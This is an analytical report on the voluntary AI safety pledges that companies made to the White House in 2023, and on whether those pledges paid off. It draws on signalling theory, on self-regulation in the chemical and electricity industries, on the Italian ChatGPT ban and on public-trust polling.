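# What AI companies gained from their public safety pledges of 2023

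## What AI companies pledged in 2023 and what counts as a return

In 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems made public promises about safety. The best known are the eight voluntary commitments negotiated by President Joe Biden's White House, which seven companies signed on 21 July and another eight on 12 September. Some companies added promises of their own, and four of them founded an industry body. No law required any of this, and companies faced no set penalty for failing to keep their promises.

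Safety pledges can also benefit the companies that make them, perhaps by winning public trust, customers, or influence with officials. Finding out whether the 2023 pledges did so requires knowing what the companies promised, then deciding which of their later gains resulted from those pledges.

### The pledges in order

Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, traced the White House commitments to a meeting in May 2023 between AI executives, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. Months of back-and-forth over the wording followed. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent executives to the White House to announce the result. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, each company undertook to:

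1. Attack its own models before major releases to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, a practice that engineers call red-teaming, and bring in outside experts to do the same. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangers and about attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for common standards.
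3. Protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-made sound and pictures so that users can recognise them, and offer tools for checking whether its own system made them.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, its limits, its proper and improper uses and its results in safety tests.
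7. Give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support the training of students and workers.

The companies meant these promises to hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Some signatories went further than the common text. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft also backed a national registry of high-risk AI systems. OpenAI had promised on 5 July to put a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then into research on controlling AI far smarter than people.

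On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, shared practices and contact with policymakers. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, opened membership to companies that develop frontier models and "demonstrate strong commitment to frontier model safety". The Forum gave its founders a way to meet the second commitment within a week of making it. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the other three signatories had not joined. Amazon and Meta did so in May 2024.

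Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House commitments in a second round on 12 September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Several of these companies did not compete with OpenAI or Google to build the largest models. Nvidia designs chips, for instance, and Salesforce sells business software. The revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), accommodated them by stating that responsibilities differ with a company's role and asked for tests for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary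 Commitment* (2024).

A week after the September round, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. If Anthropic could not apply the safeguards for a model's level, it would pause further scaling or delay release. The eight White House commitments contain no such condition, so a company could keep them all without ever having to stop work on a model.

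Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in time for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic restated its September policy, described the promise to pause as perhaps its most notable feature, and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt something similar.

### How much the White House commitments asked

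Much of the July list described things the companies already did. Most of the seven ran internal red-teaming exercises before they signed. According to Diamond, the new part was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test systems before release. Their joint pledge to mark AI-made images and audio was also new. Public reports on models were not entirely new, since OpenAI had published one with GPT-4 in March. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that companies had a clear financial motive to protect model weights, because training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars. The seventh and eighth commitments are so general that it is hard to say what a company would have had to do differently to keep them.

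The signatories openly presented the pledge as a continuation of existing work. Microsoft described it as an extension of a programme it had been building for seven years, and in *Moving AI governance forward* OpenAI promised to "continue" its work on governance and on tests for dangerous capabilities. White House officials conceded that some companies had already put some of the commitments into practice, but FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that one official told reporters the commitments would change the status quo in some cases. A company can gain from pledging to do what it already does, but that gain can't come from a change in its practices.

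The promises also covered less than they seemed to. Where the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model would have to surpass. The limit applies to five of the eight commitments: testing, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, marking of content and public reports. The testing and reporting promises therefore did not cover GPT-4 when businesses bought access to it in the autumn of 2023.

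The wording leaves open whether the "current" frontier means the frontier in July 2023 or on the day of each release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took the commitments to cover the next generation of models (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). If "current" means the day of release, the commitments would bind only a company whose new model was more powerful than every rival's. For the companies that signed in September, the promises covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. On paper, Cohere, which signed in September, had therefore promised to test and report on its next flagship even if that model was far weaker than GPT-4, while Meta, which signed in July, had made no such promise for a model that weak.

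Few members of the public probably knew about these limits. In the official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", with no restriction to future models, and to making sure users know when content is AI-generated. The detailed text applies the second commitment only to sound and pictures, but Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that text would be marked too. Any public trust the companies gained from the pledge was probably based on this broader version, which they had not signed.

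The full text also had gaps. Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to make its weights downloadable. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, called the treatment of downloadable weights "a gaping hole", because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

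No body checked compliance. White House officials acknowledged that they could not enforce the pledges, and Axios found no criteria for judging whether a company had met them and no timetable for outside checks. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that some commitments called for third-party oversight, but neither the companies nor the government had specified who would do the auditing. The only legal risk was indirect. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that these could include breaking a public promise like the pledges.

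Two years after the pledges, outsiders still had little evidence by which to judge the companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Their scores, which ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, measure what the companies had chosen to disclose by the end of 2024. The study could not establish whether the companies had changed their conduct because they signed.

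### What a company could gain

A return on a pledge is money, standing, access or staff that a company would not have gained without the pledge. Five kinds of return were plausible in 2023.

One return is legitimacy, the general belief that it is proper for a company to keep doing what it does. That belief was in some doubt, as Axios reported that key officials considered the rollout of the first wave of AI products reckless. A second return is a place in policymaking. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws, and *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) suggested that the Frontier Model Forum might be the first true AI lobby. A company could also gain if new laws never passed. The commitments fell well short of bills then before Congress,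 and Axios saw them as a possible excuse for moving slowly on those bills.

A pledge can also bring in business, if customers buy or investors pay more for a stake because they trust the company to avoid disasters. It can help with recruiting, since researchers who worry about the dangers of AI may prefer an employer that has made public commitments. The last kind of return is government contracts. The September fact sheet mentioned forthcoming guidance on how federal agencies should buy AI, centred on the public's rights and safety, and a signatory could hope to look like the safer supplier. Neither the fact sheet nor the commitments required companies to sign in order to sell to the government.

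Outsiders know much more about what Anthropic gained than about what other signatories gained, because Anthropic's court filings and share prospectus are public. Having more evidence about Anthropic does not by itself mean that it gained the most.

Even where the figures are reliable, a rise after July 2023 is weak evidence that the pledge caused it. Suppose a signatory sold twice as much in the year after it signed as in the year before. Demand for all generative AI was rising, so the whole increase can't be credited to the pledge. If the company would have grown by 95% without signing, the pledge accounts for only the last five percentage points. If its sales would have doubled anyway, the pledge added nothing to them. Measuring the return requires a comparison with the counterfactual, the same company in the same year with no pledge, which nobody can observe.

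Investment raises the same difficulty. On the day the first companies signed, O'Brien and Miller described a surge of commercial money into generative AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023), Anthropic and Inflection had together raised more than $1.7 billion in the preceding few months. Investors therefore did not need the White House commitments to put large sums into either company, although they may have known that some pledge was coming.

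The usual remedy is to compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, named two notable absentees from the July list, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI. Neither is a good match, because Apple earned its money from phones and computers and signed a year later, and xAI was only a few months old. The seven July signatories already included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models, as Fist remarked, so hardly any comparable companies were left. Companies also chose whether to sign. Those that already did most of what the pledges covered had the least to change, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that customers and officials valued long before July.

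### Signing, reputation and conduct

The claim that safety benefited an AI company can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often useless for the others.

A benefit counts as a return on signing if it comes from being a signatory. It should begin at about the date of signature, and a careless signatory should receive as much of it as a careful one, at least until someone notices the carelessness. Executives went to the White House on 21 July to announce the pledge, but that access was not clearly a return for every company. Biden and Harris had already convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, before there were any commitments to sign.

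A return to reputation comes from a wider belief that a company is cautious. That belief can come from any source, such as the company's research, its founders' speeches or its advertising. Signatories can have very different reputations for caution. A bank might pick Anthropic over OpenAI because it thinks Anthropic is more careful. The White House commitments cannot explain that choice, since both companies signed them on the same day. Anthropic's own policy might explain part of it, and so might an image the company had before it published any policy.

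A company earns a return to conduct by doing something costly, such as paying outside testers, holding back a finished model or turning down a contract. A customer whose own engineers find a model harder to abuse is paying for conduct, and would stop paying if the model became easier to abuse, whatever the company had pledged. Conduct can also cause losses, such as sales lost to competitors when a release is delayed, and these must be subtracted from any gain. Where outsiders cannot check what a company does, it may keep profiting from its reputation for some time after the conduct has lapsed.

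The Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily the returns to a promise, a reputation and actual conduct can be confused. When Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, it had promised to pause under certain conditions but had not yet had to pause under the policy. Any benefit it gained from the policy that autumn came from the promise, or from the reputation that the promise reinforced. The value of its conduct could be seen only later, if Anthropic held a model back at some expense, or if it gave up the promise and customers, recruits and officials had to decide whether they minded.

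## Before 2023: why a pledge can pay, and what other industries' pledges earned

A business choosing an AI supplier cannot see how careful the developer is. It can try the product, but it cannot watch the safety tests or find out which known flaws the developer left unfixed. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin observed in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that even large corporate customers did not know how to measure the risks of AI. Officials, investors and job applicants face much the same problem. Economists analyse such situations with signalling theory, in which the party that knows more does something visible and the other party draws conclusions from it. The theory gives conditions under which a pledge should benefit the company that makes it, and the chemical and electricity industries made enough pledges before 2023 to test some of those conditions.

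### When buyers should believe a pledge

Suppose some developers are careful, others are careless, and any of them can sign a public pledge to test its models thoroughly. If signing costs nothing, all of them will sign, and buyers will learn nothing from the signatures. Economists call a costless statement like this cheap talk, even if it is true. Buyers learn something only if signing is too costly for careless developers. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for.

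For a careless developer, the main cost of a pledge is the risk of getting caught. Let B be the gain from being believed, q the chance that outsiders discover the broken promise, and P the penalty if they do, counting fines, lost customers and damage to the company's name. A careless signatory can expect to come out ahead by B minus qP. It will stay away only if

qP > B.

If B is $100 million and q is 10%, P must exceed $1 billion, ten times the gain. This assumes the company keeps what it earned before it was found out. If it lost that gain too, a penalty above $900 million would be enough. The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. At 50%, a penalty above $200 million would deter a careless firm from signing, while at 1% it would take more than $10 billion. The White House commitments had no inspectors and no set penalty, so a careless signatory had little to fear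 beyond bad publicity and a possible case for deceptive practices.

The careful firms must also want to sign. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), drew on the economist Michael Spence for a fuller list of conditions. Joining must be worthwhile for good performers but too burdensome for poor ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must certify that members comply, and the public must be able to reward or punish firms individually. AI customers in 2023 could switch vendors, but they had no auditor to tell them which ones were keeping their pledges.

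Even a pledge that meets these conditions can lose credibility. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about promises between states, but two of the problems it raises also apply to companies. First, the gain from being believed may outgrow the penalty for being caught. If the gain rises from $100 million to $1 billion while the chance of discovery stays at 10%, the penalty has to rise from $1 billion to $10 billion to keep careless firms from pledging. Second, a company that was careful in 2023 may later have new managers, new investors or a stronger rival, and then its old promise is a poor guide to what it will do.

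### What is left when nearly everyone signs

Since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the White House commitments, the signature gave customers no reason to prefer one of them. It may even have hurt the most careful company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), called a common industry code a potential "smoke screen". Without a common code, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common code makes the firms look alike, so a careful company gets the same credit as rivals that have done less to deserve it.

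A pledge that everyone signs can still benefit the whole industry. If it makes the public or Congress less hostile to AI, all developers gain, including those that never signed. In a study of trade association codes, published by the US National Academies, Nash noted that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining it. Nash also found that such codes arise in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

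When a pledge benefits every firm in an industry, including those that don't join, each firm has a reason to leave the work to others. King and Lenox argued that the largest and best-known firms may join anyway, because they bear so much of any damage to the industry's reputation. Michael Lenox tested a related idea on ten years of data from the chemical industry in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006). He found more support for the idea that firms joined to sustain an institution that helped the whole industry than for the idea that they joined for a benefit only members received.

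The seven companies that signed the White House commitments could together have gained a great deal even if hardly any of the gain depended on any one of them signing. This makes each company's return from signing hard to measure. If Amazon had refused and the other six had gone ahead, Amazon would still have enjoyed most of whatever goodwill the pledge won for AI companies. Its own signature earned it very little of that goodwill, unless its refusal would have made the whole agreement collapse.

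A company can also sign a pledge to avoid being criticised for staying out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, give an example from the Climate Challenge, a 1990s programme in which US electric utilities promised to limit greenhouse gases. Nine months after most participants had agreed to join, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, citing its absence from the programme as one reason. Unlike the shared gain, this benefit depends on a company's own signature, and it probably grows as fewer companies remain outside.

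### Paying for a signal

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper examines how governments and AI companies can convince others of their intentions. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down, and distinguishes four kinds of these signals.

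| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | From the start | Large investments in facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | In the future, as it keeps the commitment | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Up front, with a chance of earning the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

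The White House commitments are almost a textbook case of tying hands. This is the weakest of the four kinds when nobody is checking, because the company loses nothing until someone catches it breaking its promise. Anthropic's promise to pause was also of this kind in September 2023, and would become an installment cost only if the company actually stopped work and lost sales. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power likewise put only its reputation at risk until researchers received the computers.

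Some of the promised work required money early on. Building a testing team or securing model weights is a sunk cost. Research on making models easier to understand is a reducible cost, meaning that the company may recover some of it through better products. But spending is evidence that a company is careful only if a careless one would have spent less. Developers had a financial motive to protect their weights anyway, so their spending on weight security is weak evidence of how they treat the public.

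*Decoding Intentions* also compared how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved before the pledges. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long account of its risks and safety tests. Imbrie and colleagues thought this did little to signal a commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and appeared to set off "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. Anthropic had held back its model Claude until another company released a product of similar ability. The report treated the delay as a signal with installment costs, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not later recover. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report was published and left the following month.

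Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is a better signal than a promise, but an ambiguous one. Outsiders could not see how ready Claude was or how much income Anthropic had given up, and a company short of staff or computing power might have waited just as long. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. Any trust Anthropic won by waiting came from its conduct, since it had not yet made a pledge.

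### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The closest precedent for an industry-wide pledge of good conduct is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, and companies graded their own progress. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

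King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. US law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as the inequality would predict for a pledge with small penalties. Members did not clean up faster after joining. In some of the analyses they improved more slowly than non-members, but that gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they advised caution about any claim that the programme did harm.

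Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone would have made the pledge look very successful. Avoiding that mistake requires a comparison with non-members, and the AI industry has hardly any. AI companies also have no legal duty to report a measure comparable to pounds of toxic emissions, so a similar test of their conduct would have to rely largely on what they choose to publish.

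Members of Responsible Care benefited from joining, although their pollution was no better than that of other companies. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. They used abnormal returns, the part of a share-price change that general market movements do not explain. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company lowered the shares of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the programme began.

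That is good evidence of a shared gain, though the programme's role in it is harder to prove. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply begun to forget Bhopal, and found that the passing of time did not explain the result. Other things about the industry may still have changed around 1990. Non-members benefited too. When another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members' shares, but an accident at a member's plant did less damage to other companies' shares than one at a non-member's plant.

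Barnett and King thought openness was the likely reason. Members had given thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and arranged to help one another in emergencies, so an accident came as less of a shock. If they are right, Responsible Care's return came partly from the work members put into explaining themselves, even though they failed to cut pollution faster. An AI company that signs a pledge and then publishes little would be leaving out the more useful part of the programme. The AI industry also had not had a disaster like Bhopal by 2023, so it had no lost protection for a pledge to win back. The pledge's value as insurance would show only after a serious accident at one of the signatories.

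In reply to the critical research, the chemical industry said it had replaced its programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Andrew King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have both an outside threat to discipline members and an impartial check on what they do. The US nuclear industry had both. Its own inspection body twice passed its findings on a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A regulator that backs a pledge in this way raises both the chance that a member is caught breaking it and the penalty for doing so.

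### Climate promises and their price

Investors can also dislike a pledge because they believe the company will keep it. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) studied 117 announcements by US-listed companies between 1993 and 2008, excluding any that coincided with other major company news. Most concerned Climate Leaders, a government programme whose members measured their greenhouse gas emissions and then set targets for cutting them. Over the three days around the announcement, companies that joined lost about 1.0% of their share value on average, and those that later named a target lost another 1.1%. The average loss for companies that joined was $3 billion, excluding the market turmoil of autumn 2008.

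Twenty of the announcements concerned Ceres, a network whose members endorsed ten general environmental principles. The members' share prices showed no statistically significant change. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn suggested that investors could not work out what such broad principles would cost. Most of the White House commitments resemble the Ceres principles more than an emissions target, so this evidence suggests that shareholders should have expected little gain or loss from them. Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough to worry investors, but the company had no publicly traded shares in 2023, so there was no share price reaction to measure.

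These losses do not show whether costly pledges pay, because companies chose when to join and an announcement may have revealed something else about them, such as a shortage of better ways to invest. Wassmer and Cueto found that, in much the same period, shares rose on news of 183 environmental initiatives by 71 large US companies from 2002 to 2008. AI safety also differs from climate protection because a business that uses a more reliable AI model gets some of the benefit itself and may pay for it, while most of the benefit of a company's emissions cuts goes to people who never buy from it.

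Evidence from the Climate Challenge suggests that companies that sign a pledge early may differ from those that sign late. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared 132 electric utilities from 1995 to 2000. Early joiners had helped to design the programme and signed at a ceremony in March 1995 attended by Vice President Al Gore. Members could leave whenever they liked, and the government imposed no penalties for missing a goal. The early joiners cut their emissions more than utilities that stayed out, while the late joiners did no better than non-members. Members as a whole did not differ significantly from non-members.

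Late joiners could therefore call themselves members without cutting emissions any more than companies that had promised nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho described joining without following through as a relatively cheap way to gain legitimacy. They measured emissions but not what the public or officials thought of each utility, so their study is stronger evidence that late joiners did little than that they benefited much. The programme may not explain the early joiners' better record, because they faced more political pressure, were more visible and had already invested more in environmental improvements.

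The same division between early and late joiners fits the AI signatories poorly. The companies that negotiated the July text would be the early joiners and Apple the latecomer, and Apple did come last in the disclosure scores by Wang and colleagues. But Apple had signed only five months before the period covered by those scores ended. The September group fits even less well. Its members joined after less than two months, and several were in a different line of business, so an outsider can infer much less from late signing by Nvidia or Salesforce than from late signing by an electric utility.

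## November 2022 to 2023: public alarm after ChatGPT and what the pledges did for the companies' standing

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% in the first week of August 2023. The companies that signed the White House commitments that summer faced a wary public, as the chemical companies had in 1989.

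In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused and no government forced one to, but the idea of halting AI development now had famous supporters.

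Within days Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for four weeks. In mid-July, about a week before the White House ceremony, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had protected users' data and whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them.

Polls from those months suggest that few Americans would have taken a company's word on safety. In May 2023 Gallup (2023) asked 5,458 adults how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 79% answered "not much" or "not at all". YouGov polled 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July, finishing on the day of the ceremony, for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% wanted AI development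 to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. It also reports that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, the finding most relevant to a voluntary pledge.

### What Italy's ban cost

The Italian ban is the best evidence from this period of how losing permission to operate can hurt a company. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, trace the ban to a security flaw that, for nine hours in March, let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The Italian authority found that OpenAI had broken privacy law and on 30 March ordered it to temporarily stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. It blocked Italian users the next day and restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for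 training. By then France, Spain and Germany had also announced investigations.

Investors had no warning of the ban, and the authority's reasons were unrelated to ChatGPT's usefulness to business, so Bertomeu and colleagues could treat the ban as a natural experiment. They sorted Italian listed companies by their exposure to generative AI, meaning how much of their work the technology could do or speed up. Earlier researchers had rated the tasks of each occupation this way and averaged the ratings for each industry. Companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services counted as highly exposed. The main analysis left out finance because European banks were in trouble that spring for other reasons.

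They then matched 228 Italian companies with 228 from elsewhere in the European Union and Britain, by industry, size and profitability. Leaving aside the statistical controls, the estimate is a difference between two gaps in share returns over the four weeks:

effect = (exposed Italian − other Italian) − (exposed foreign − other foreign).

The estimated loss for exposed Italian companies was 8.7%. Outside Italy, exposed companies did 4.7% better than the rest during the ban, so in Italy they did roughly 4% worse. About half of the estimated loss was therefore a gain that exposed Italian companies missed.

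Two other measures of exposure gave similar results. One used Google searches about AI in the countries where a company's shareholders lived, and the other counted AI-related words in the company's 2022 annual report. Companies younger than the median for their industry trailed older ones by 6.8%, perhaps because ChatGPT had been helping them compete with bigger rivals. Bertomeu and colleagues also checked whether exposed companies simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, exposed companies did no worse than others.

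The estimated fall of 8.7% still looks too large to be explained by four weeks without ChatGPT. A company whose shares trade at 15 times its yearly profit earns about 0.6% of its market value in a month, so even losing all of that profit would not justify such a fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of software developers during the ban, also notes that they had several ways round it and that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Investors may have expected lasting restrictions on AI in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards this explanation, because the shares had not recovered two months after the service returned. Something else may also have hurt the same companies in April 2023.

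The losses were confined to certain companies. The October 2023 version of the study found no statistically significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole, although *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a paper on the economics of generative AI, reports that the same team found a market-wide loss of 1.3% to 1.8% in the first days. The share-price result also comes from a working paper. The team later published its research in a journal as *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), but the abstract covers financial analysts and market efficiency and does not mention the 8.7% figure.

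All these figures describe companies that could use AI. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the study cannot estimate OpenAI's own loss, which included four weeks of business in Italy and the cost of the changes. The figures relate only indirectly to a developer's legitimacy. If customers lose money when a regulator blocks their supplier, they have a reason to prefer a supplier that regulators are likely to leave alone. The White House commitments would have offered little protection against a repeat of the Italian case, because the companies' only promise on personal data was to research ways of protecting privacy. OpenAI regained access to Italy by making specific changes that the regulator could check.

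### What experts made of the July ceremony

Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave one of the most favourable assessments of the pledge. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) argued that the promised tests and reports would create a paper trail that the Federal Trade Commission could use against companies that misled consumers. Voluntary disclosure also avoided a legal obstacle. A court had struck down a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled speech, and a law forcing AI companies to open up their models might fail for the same reason. Nonnecke's third reason was that the pledge encouraged fierce competitors to share what they knew about dangers, as four of them had begun to do in the Frontier Model Forum.

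Such records would make a broken promise easier to prove, which would make the pledge a more credible signal. But the commitments did not cover models already on sale, and Nonnecke conceded that companies had strong financial reasons to write flattering reports.

Researchers at CNAS were more guarded. Paul Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Tim Fist thought the commitments deserved applause but wanted a way for companies to prove they had done enough, particularly on security, where doing something on paper can be very different from doing it well. Michael Depp complained that the administration's work on AI safety had so far been mostly non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks.

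Others doubted that the companies would follow through. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, said that many technology companies had failed to live up to such pledges before. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), an Associated Press story on the announcement, included his remark and reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried that the regulation under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could afford to comply. The companies were already doing much of what they promised.

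Supporters and critics largely agreed on what the text required, but they compared it with different alternatives. Nonnecke thought that party politics would keep Congress from passing anything stronger, and by that standard a voluntary pledge was real progress. It looks much weaker beside the binding law that the European Union was about to pass. The praise went mainly to the agreement, and even its supporters did not vouch for the companies. Any standing the companies gained among these experts depended on further action.

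### Whether public trust improved

The Gallup question from May 2023 comes closest to a before-and-after test, because Gallup has repeated it every year. In spring 2024, 77% of the 5,835 adults surveyed had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Gallup called this similar to the previous year's 79%. The share with at least some trust reached 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

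Two other series cover much of the same period. The AI Policy Institute asked voters in July 2023 and again in June 2026 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether they trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), compiles the Ipsos answers.

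| Pollster and answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US adults: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December) | 52% (31 July to 6 August) | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup, US adults: at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | – | 21% (May) | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| AI Policy Institute, US voters: more concerned than excited | – | 62% (18 to 21 July) | – | – | 56% |
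| Ipsos, worldwide: trust companies that use AI to protect personal data | – | 50% | 47% | 48% | – |

None of these series shows a jump in trust after July 2023. The eight-point rise in Gallup's series came between spring 2024 and spring 2025, so a pledge signed in 2023 is an unlikely explanation. The fall from 62% to 56% in the AI Policy Institute's figures may not be a real change, because the second poll used a different supplier's panel and surveyed likely voters. Excitement also fell, from 21% to 18%.

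Concern in the Pew series rose by 14 points and then stopped rising at about the time the companies signed. The pledge may have helped to stop the rise, or concern may have peaked in the spring, when the public first heard calls for a pause, and stayed there. There was no Pew survey between December 2022 and the ceremony, so the series can't show which explanation is right. The totals also combine opposite trends among age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern rising from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and falling from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

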